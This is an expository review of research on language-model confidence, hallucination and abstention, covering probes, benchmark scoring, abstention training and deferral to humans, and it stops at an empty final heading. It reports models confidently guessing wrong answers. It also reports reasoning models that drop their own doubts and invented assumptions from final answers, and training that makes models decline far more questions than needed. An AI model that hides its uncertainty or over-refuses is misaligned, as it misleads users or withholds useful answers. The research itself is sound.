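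A probe that predicts a model's uncertainty may only have learned which kinds of question tend to produce inconsistent answers. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the probes usually beat chance from the model's first or second layer onwards. However, in 9 of 11 comparisons, a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at those layers. Deeper in the network, the best probe beat the word-based classifier in all 11 comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC, although choosing the best of 21 depths favours the probe.

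There is less evidence from recent reasoning models. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found that a probe on Qwen3.6-27B could distinguish known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.887. Such a probe could help flag questions about obscure people, but a model can also be wrong about well-known ones.

### Comparing the signals

Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 questions, after recalibrating the scores:

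| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

*Resolution* measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence, so higher is better. For the other two measures, lower is better. The models answered only 28% of these questions correctly, and stated confidence was well calibrated largely because it stayed near that figure. Assigning 28% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.202. A team that chose the signal with the lowest calibration error would have picked the one that was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

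The ranking is less clear for larger models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared signals from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Correctness correlated at 0.31 with agreement, 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.19 with P(True), but the margins of error overlapped widely. Stated confidence was also unusable for 11 of the 50 questions.

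Althoubi computed twelve confidence signals on eight open models, four of them with reasoning. In one test, a model answered each question eight times, and each answer counted as a vote weighted by confidence. Across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, no weighting was reliably better than picking the most common answer. The weighted and unweighted votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. This doesn't rule out using the same signals to decide when a model should abstain, which requires ranking different questions rather than different answers to one question.

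Combined signals still need testing on new kinds of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* averaged the stated confidence of the answers that agreed with the majority. This score had a calibration error of 0.18 on the kinds of question used in training and 0.31 on others. Extra calibration training reduced these errors to 0.10 and 0.18. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

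### Does confidence cause a model to abstain?

A system can apply a threshold to any of these signals outside the model, or its prompt can let the model choose to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested whether internal confidence drives that choice. The four-phase study covered GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. It excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because that model abstained on only 4% of questions.

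The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. The researchers turned them into multiple-choice questions by adding three wrong options: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. They used 1,000 questions to calibrate the probabilities and another 1,000 for the main experiment.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded the calibrated probability of the chosen option and, in a separate run, asked the model to rate its answer on a ten-level scale from "no chance" to "almost certain".

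The second phase added abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first phase predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain at a confidence of about 77%, its *implicit threshold*. Abstention declined gradually as confidence rose. The fitted curve implies that GPT-4o abstained about 73% of the time at 57% confidence and about 27% of the time at 97% confidence.

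GPT-4o was not very good at choosing which questions to decline. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 69% of those it gave. The prompt also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. The 77% threshold therefore applies to GPT-4o under this prompt and could differ under another.

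The third phase tested cause and effect in Gemma 3 27B, whose internals are open. The researchers took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a "confidence direction". They then applied *activation steering*, adding this direction to the model's activations or subtracting it from them while the model answered 500 other questions.

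Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, with both figures averaged over interventions at layers 30 to 40. The researchers attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

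As coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, so steering changed how often the model abstained much more than how well it chose when to abstain. The direction may contain a tendency to choose the abstention option as well as confidence in the answer, because the researchers selected the two groups partly by the probability of that option.

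In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds. In contrast, Wang and colleagues found that models hardly responded to penalties for errors, perhaps because a model given a penalty has to work out the threshold itself. But GPT-4o did not follow the thresholds literally. When its calibrated confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of about 46%. Gemma rarely abstained with the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. A team that puts a threshold in a prompt therefore has to measure the resulting error rate.

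### Commitment and correctness

In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran examined this mismatch in a later study, from June 2026. A model answered a question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and had to either abstain or commit to the answer, which would then go to a fictitious user.

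On average, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format. The difference was about as large in reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, as in models without reasoning. For token probability, the average difference was close to zero.

Such a difference could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its rough estimate fell below a threshold, the estimate would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. In the models without reasoning, what remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than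 guessing. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect a readiness to commit to an answer that is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The test relies on token probability capturing most of the model's evidence about correctness, which is less plausible for reasoning models.

Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern. A probe applied just after the model had answered predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. This direction came from activations recorded before the prompt mentioned abstention, so the result avoids the weakness in the earlier steering experiment. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) also found that models encode calibration and stated confidence in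 orthogonal directions.

The two studies are compatible. The first shows that internal confidence influences whether a model abstains, and the second shows that the model can still abstain on the wrong questions despite this influence. Stated confidence may still be useful, especially where token probabilities are unavailable or uninformative, but a team should check it against labelled answers instead of the model's decisions to abstain.

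### Errors that a model repeats

Agreement and semantic entropy cannot detect an error that a model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero, the same as ten identical right ones. The University of Oxford (2024) announcement of semantic entropy quotes Farquhar: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied such errors, and Althoubi reports that semantic entropy detected them with an AUROC of only 0.46, compared with 0.88 for errors that varied between samples.

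These errors can be common on hard questions. Ding analysed runs in which OpenAI models answered each GPQA Diamond question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of these majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini had about the same overall accuracy but reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The runs came from 53 participants in a university course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. In a smaller test with known versions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, although the two models had identical accuracy.

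Some of this agreement was unrelated to the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that the model often chose an option because of its position in the list.

Reasoning makes a model's remaining wrong answers more alike. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are the same. For example, if six of eight answers are wrong, and four of those six are identical while the other two match no other answer, the probability is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 raised this probability in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five datasets. With the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond.

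Reasoning also made errors much less frequent. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. A system that uses a reasoning model may therefore give fewer wrong answers but catch a smaller proportion of them by looking for disagreement.

### A second model as checker

A second model can expose a repeated error if it does not make the same one. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The paper proposes passing the first model's answer through a second model and training a probe on the second model's activations, which clearly improved the detection of consistent errors. However, models from different companies can still share mistakes. In an exploratory test, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose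 the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

A checker can also examine the argument for an answer. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a protocol in which the first model supports its answer with three to five claims that the checker can examine separately. The checker accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, and the first model can respond or change its answer. The system reports an answer only if the checker accepts it and the first model has never changed it.

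On GPQA Diamond, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its checker reported answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of these were right. GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 mini reported answers to 43%, and 97.6% of these were right. About 63% of the answers the GPT pair withheld were also right, so it withheld correct answers to roughly 36% of all questions. The Claude pair used about three model calls per question, compared with eight for the agreement method in the same study.

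The protocol borrows its structure from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a verifier can be nearly certain to reject a false claim. Sedoc and colleagues stress that this guarantee doesn't apply to language models, because a checker can miss a flaw or accept a persuasive wrong argument. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, some weaker pairs accepted answers that were only as accurate as the ones they rejected, or less accurate. Teams therefore need to retest a checker that works on one set of questions before using it on harder ones.

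## Training and grading language models to say "I don't know"

A filter outside a language model can withhold its doubtful answers, but without one, a chatbot abstains only if the model itself writes "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and getting three different answers, all wrong. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

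The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces hallucinations to two stages of development. *Pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, produces errors even if all the text is true. Later training could remove many of these errors, but they persist because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing.

### Why pretraining produces errors

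Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with the easier task of classifying them as valid or false. They prove that a pretrained model that would do poorly at this classification must also generate many errors.

Half of their classification test consists of true statements from the same source as the training text. The other half consists of errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is

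generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures a mismatch between the model and its training text.

For example, a question about one person's birthday has 1 right answer and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its classification error rate is 50%. The formula gives a generation error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

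The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. A false statement above it has a probability of more than 1/|E| when the model writes text, but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate. True statements below the cut-off also count as classification errors. If the training text often contains such statements, a model that matches the text must often write low-probability statements. Few of these can be true, because there are few true statements to choose from.

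The mismatch δ is the difference between how often training text falls above the cut-off and how often the model's text does. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, which concerns the probabilities the model assigns to texts rather than the confidence it states in an answer. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the training text better by rescaling its probabilities.

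A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because, if the training text mostly contains answers, such a model has a δ close to 1 and the lower bound on errors disappears. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable in a finished model, but avoiding it requires later training that moves the model away from the text it learned from.

### Facts seen once

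A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can only guess one it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

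A model may well memorise a fact it has seen once, but the number of facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how many are missing altogether, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays are about people who appear in the text only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people who don't appear in it at all.

The full theorem lowers the bound to account for finite data. With δ at zero and ten million training examples, 20% of which appear only once, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 15%. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely support this relationship.

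Models can hallucinate even about facts that are not rare. For example, websites and CVs repeat the titles of academic papers many times, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models also miscount the letters in a word, partly because they process text as tokens instead of letters.

### Why guessing wins

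Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining earns nothing, but even a random guess at someone's birthday has a small chance of earning a point, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On WildBench's 10-point scale, "I don't know" might still earn only 3 or 4 points, less than the 5 or 6 given to a fair answer with some hallucinations.

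They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kumaran and colleagues used. The last column shows the score per 100 questions if 1 point is subtracted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy but gives almost four times as many wrong answers, so a developer who chose between the models by accuracy would pick the one that guesses.

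### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose including the scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. For example, they might tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, they tell the model to make its best guess. When they told both OpenAI models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from its abstentions.

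The main experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. It used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, for which the best confidence thresholds for answering are 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. With an open rubric and no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

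Each cell gives the average score without this check, then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
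| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On ordinary questions, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, the check raised the score of every model at every penalty.

The second column of scores complicates the case for open rubrics. A penalty of 1 made the check worthwhile for all four models even when nobody had told them about the penalty. Stating the rule also let the models adapt, which raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. The gain at a penalty of 0 came from a different method, choosing between two answers, so it doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers scores when only accuracy counts.

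Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. With a penalty of 3, the score is negative whenever fewer than 75% of the answers a model gives are right. Unlike the models that Wang and colleagues tested, these models abstained more at higher penalties, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to follow stated thresholds in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. They therefore see value in tests with unstated rules, where the model must judge for itself how serious an error would be.

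### How developers train abstention

Developers can use examples to teach a model to abstain. In R-Tuning, a method from 2024, they first test the model on a set of training questions. They then label the questions it can't answer "I don't know" and fine-tune the model on the result. The labels depend on what the model could answer when it was tested. If later training teaches it some of these facts, the old labels would train it to withhold answers it now gets right.

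Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring the model's own attempts. TruthRL (2026) gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. As in an exam that deducts one point for each wrong answer, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.5. If abstaining earns r instead of 0, this threshold becomes (1 + r)/2, so it should be 0.75 when r is 0.5 and 0.25 when r is −0.5.

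In practice, changing the reward has little effect on the threshold. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used TruthRL to train three models at each of these three rewards and tested them on three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on the PopQA dataset, coverage *fell* from 45.5% to 38.2% as the reward for abstaining went down.

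Zhang and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2026), who attribute the problem to vanishing training signals. Methods of this type learn from differences in reward between several attempts at the same question. If the model abstains on every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

Another approach rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately, as Damani and colleagues (2026) do. The model gives an answer with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and a simple reward is

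reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, stating 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.49 and stating 1 has an expected reward of 0.40. The honest number always does best, and a likelier answer always has a higher expected reward, so the model has no reason to prefer easy but wrong answers. The developer can then set a threshold on q.

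Calibrated confidence scores can still rank answers poorly. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore base their training reward on the area under the risk–coverage curve. They report a substantially better trade-off between errors and coverage than several other training methods, including on types of tasks not used in training.

*SelectLLM* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2026) builds selective prediction into fine-tuning. It optimises the model's performance on the questions it answers, while balancing this against how many it answers. SelectiveNet does something similar for classifiers. SelectLLM clearly outperformed standard baselines on general knowledge, common-sense reasoning and medical concepts. As with SelectiveNet, it is unclear whether the gain comes from better abstention or better answers.

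### Better abstention or better answers?

Zhang and colleagues answered it for TruthRL by splitting the error rate into parts. Let r₀ be the model's error rate before any abstention training and c the coverage afterwards. Then

selective risk = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) · D.

Here A is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of answered questions. D is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

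Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. The system then gives 70 answers, 16 of them wrong, for a selective risk of 22.9%. If training corrects four of those 16, 12 wrong answers remain and the risk falls to 17.1%, although the system is no better at choosing what to withhold.

TruthRL was compared with the models it was trained from, using an external confidence threshold set so that they answered the same share of questions. When confidence was measured by the average log-probability of the tokens, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, 84.6% were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL still had a lower error rate, but only because it answered more questions correctly.

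Their alternative trains the model for accuracy alone, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. After training, it scores each answer with a probe fitted on labelled answers from the trained model, then applies a threshold to the scores. The table shows average error rates among answered questions, with coverage matched in each row. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method, with rewards that change during training.

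| Abstention training | Its own error rate | Original model with semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than a threshold on a model with no extra training. The evidence that the alternative beats TruthRL is weaker. It won 17 of 27 comparisons across all three abstention rewards, and the average gain of 1.5 percentage points came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model. On the other two models, it did slightly worse than TruthRL. All three models are small, and the tests used short factual questions without web search.

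One practical advantage of the alternative is that a developer can change its coverage by moving the threshold, so a hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different thresholds. However, accuracy training sometimes damaged the model's confidence signals, especially in Llama, so a threshold based on semantic entropy or token probabilities might work less well after training than before.

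The first stage of this method uses the kind of reward that Kalai and colleagues criticise. It does no harm there because the model's guesses pass through a filter before anyone sees them. If the model's text went straight to a user, the same training would encourage it to guess.

### Questions that have no answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, but users also ask questions that have none. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight. A model that assumes a typical weight may be very confident in its arithmetic, so its confidence score might not reveal the problem.

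Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on false premises, and some were subjective, out of date or missing essential details. To create more questions with missing details, the team deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or asked for clarification.

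Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Larger models did hardly better. Llama 3.1 abstained about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) offers a possible explanation. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

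Training language models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, where they were otherwise more accurate. When the team let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it abstained less on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and no more on another.

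The models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning but left them out of the final answer. They might notice that a problem lacked a number, invent one and then report the result as fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

A prompt describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often, without adding many unnecessary abstentions. Developers can easily try this. Small differences in benchmark scores should be treated with caution because a language model judged which responses were abstentions, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The tested models also date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about models in use now.

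### Current models on a test that penalises errors

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis, gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention. Scores range from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, and its *hallucination rate*, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, was 88%.

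About a year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so models have probably improved more since 2025 than the scores show. Readers can also use the published figures to estimate how the first and third models differ.

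| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the list. It would score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if wrong answers carried no penalty, but lower if the penalty were more than about half a point per wrong answer. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of only 4%.

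A model can score higher while guessing more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and had a higher hallucination rate than Fable 5 (72.6% against 63.6%), but the same overall score. Its additional answers were right about as often as they were wrong, so with a penalty of 1 they roughly cancelled out. A user who needs answers to be at least 90% reliable would much prefer the model to abstain on those questions, so no single penalty can rank models for everyone.

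### The cost of abstaining too often

A model can also reduce its hallucinations by declining to answer most questions. Zhang and colleagues compare two models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives right answers to only about 5%, compared with 72%. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

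Some training methods make models much more likely to say "I don't know". After training with UCPO, Qwen2.5-7B answered only 14.7% of one set of questions from Google users, and 27.4% of those answers were wrong. After training with TruthRL, the same model answered 50.6%, and 40.5% of those answers were wrong. Out of 100 questions, a user would get about 11 right answers and 4 wrong ones from the UCPO model, and 30 right and 21 wrong from the TruthRL model. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the TruthRL model is better. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the UCPO model is better, though both would then score below a model that never answers.

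The number of abstentions alone does not show whether a model is too cautious. Researchers can find out by testing the model with and without the option to abstain, then checking how many of the withheld answers would have been right. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. When Kalai and colleagues told it to guess, it answered nearly all of them, but only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so most users would have been worse off with the guesses. By contrast, most of the answers that GPT-4o withheld in Kumaran and colleagues' multiple-choice test would have been right.

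A refusal is also less of a problem for users if it helps them continue. Asking a dog owner "What does your dog weigh?" delays the answer by one message, but an owner who is told only "I can't answer that" has to work out what information was missing. Hedged answers can likewise give users some of the information that a refusal would leave out.

### Is scoring the main cause of hallucination?

OpenAI's own summary of the argument is more cautious than its title suggests. OpenAI says hallucinations persist "partly" because of evaluations and acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause them. The pretraining theorem supports this, since it predicts errors before a model is tested.

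The evidence is strongest for rewards used during training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But abstention on questions with missing details had already dropped sharply at an earlier stage, when the models only imitated example responses. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few such questions. If so, a new scoring rule would not fix the drop unless developers also added more of these questions to the examples.

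Kalai and colleagues' experiment shows that one method of reducing hallucinations looks bad when models are graded on accuracy, but it doesn't show that leaderboards led developers to reject such methods. Artificial Analysis has since changed its general index, which provides a rough test of whether leaderboards influence developers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index dropped three tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding and added others, including AA-Omniscience. The hallucination rates of Google's models later fell steeply, which fits the theory, but those of some Anthropic models rose under the same scoring. Both companies changed much else about their models, so neither trend isolates the effect of the index.

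The scores at penalties of 3 and 9 are harder to explain by incentives alone, because the models were told that guessing would lose them points and still gave too many wrong answers. They may have learned to guess in earlier training, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. But they may also be unable to tell which of their answers are wrong, and a better scoring rule would reveal that problem but not fix it.

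A rule for abstaining on whole questions does not prevent errors in individual claims within a longer answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On the research questions, web search cut the rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7%, but the rate of claims that the cited source did not support fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%. A model could avoid these errors by leaving out unsupported details, so incentives may play a part here too. To reward a model for leaving them out, a test would have to check each claim against its source instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong.

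## Handing over the cases the model declines

When a system abstains, someone or something else has to deal with the case. The designer has four main options:

- *A person.* A radiologist reads the scan, or a clerk reads the smudged label.
- *A stronger model.* A small, cheap model answers most questions and passes the rest to a larger one.
- *More information.* Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, suggest ordering further laboratory tests for patients whose predictions are very uncertain. A chatbot can ask the user for a missing detail.
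- *A safe default.* A car stops at the roadside, or a payment system leaves the money where it is.

Each way of handling the declined cases makes the system more accurate only if it does better on them than the model would have. A good overall record does not guarantee this, because declined cases are usually harder than average. A larger model may make the same mistakes as the smaller one, and another test helps only if its result is relevant to the uncertain diagnosis.

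### Team accuracy

Suppose a model answers 80% of cases and gets 97% of those right. If people handle the other 20% with 85% accuracy, the team's accuracy is

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 85% = 94.6%.

If people are right on only 75% of the hard cases, the total falls to 92.6%. Whether either figure is an improvement depends on how well the model would have done on the same cases. If it would have been right on 70% of them, having it answer everything would give 91.6%, so handing cases over helps in both situations. If people were right on only 65%, the total would be 90.6%, which is worse than the model alone.

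The team also needs to be compared with people working alone. Suppose people are right on 95% of all cases and 85% of those the model declines. They must then be right on 97.5% of the rest, slightly more than the model. The team is right on 94.6% of all cases, less than people working alone, but it takes up only a fifth as much of people's time.

### A fixed number of reviewers

These figures hold only if people can review everything the model declines. If 1,000 cases arrive each day, the model declines 200. Four reviewers who can each handle 40 cases a day will fall behind by 40 cases each day, and after 20 working days 800 cases will be waiting.

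The reviewers could hurry, but if this reduced their accuracy to 75%, the team's accuracy would return to 92.6%. Alternatively, the designer could lower the threshold so that the model also answers the 40 declined cases it is most confident about. If it got 80% of those right and the reviewers stayed at 85%, the team's accuracy would be 94.4%. The second option is better here, but it means the right threshold depends on how busy the reviewers are.

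Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, let the threshold change with the length of the queue. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, e the cost of an error and M the full cost of deferring one more case. The best rule is to defer when

p < 1 − M/e.

This is Chow's rule, except that M includes the delay that the new case causes for others as well as the penalty for the review. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. If experts reviewed every case immediately, the system should defer whenever p was below 0.75. But the experts finished a case in only 35% of rounds, so the threshold was at most 0.69 and fell as the queue grew.

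A system like this also has trouble estimating its model's accuracy, because it receives the correct answer only when an expert reviews the case. If early results overstate the model's accuracy at some confidence level, the system stops deferring those cases and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy at each level, so the system keeps deferring until it has enough evidence to stop.

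Simulations tested the method with language models, using the agreement among 20 answers as the measure of confidence. On medical exam questions, agreement was a weak indicator of accuracy. When all 20 answers from Qwen3-4B agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the agreement score as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best method tested. The simulations assumed that experts are always right, so they don't show how to set the threshold when experts struggle with the same cases as the model.

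### Learning to defer

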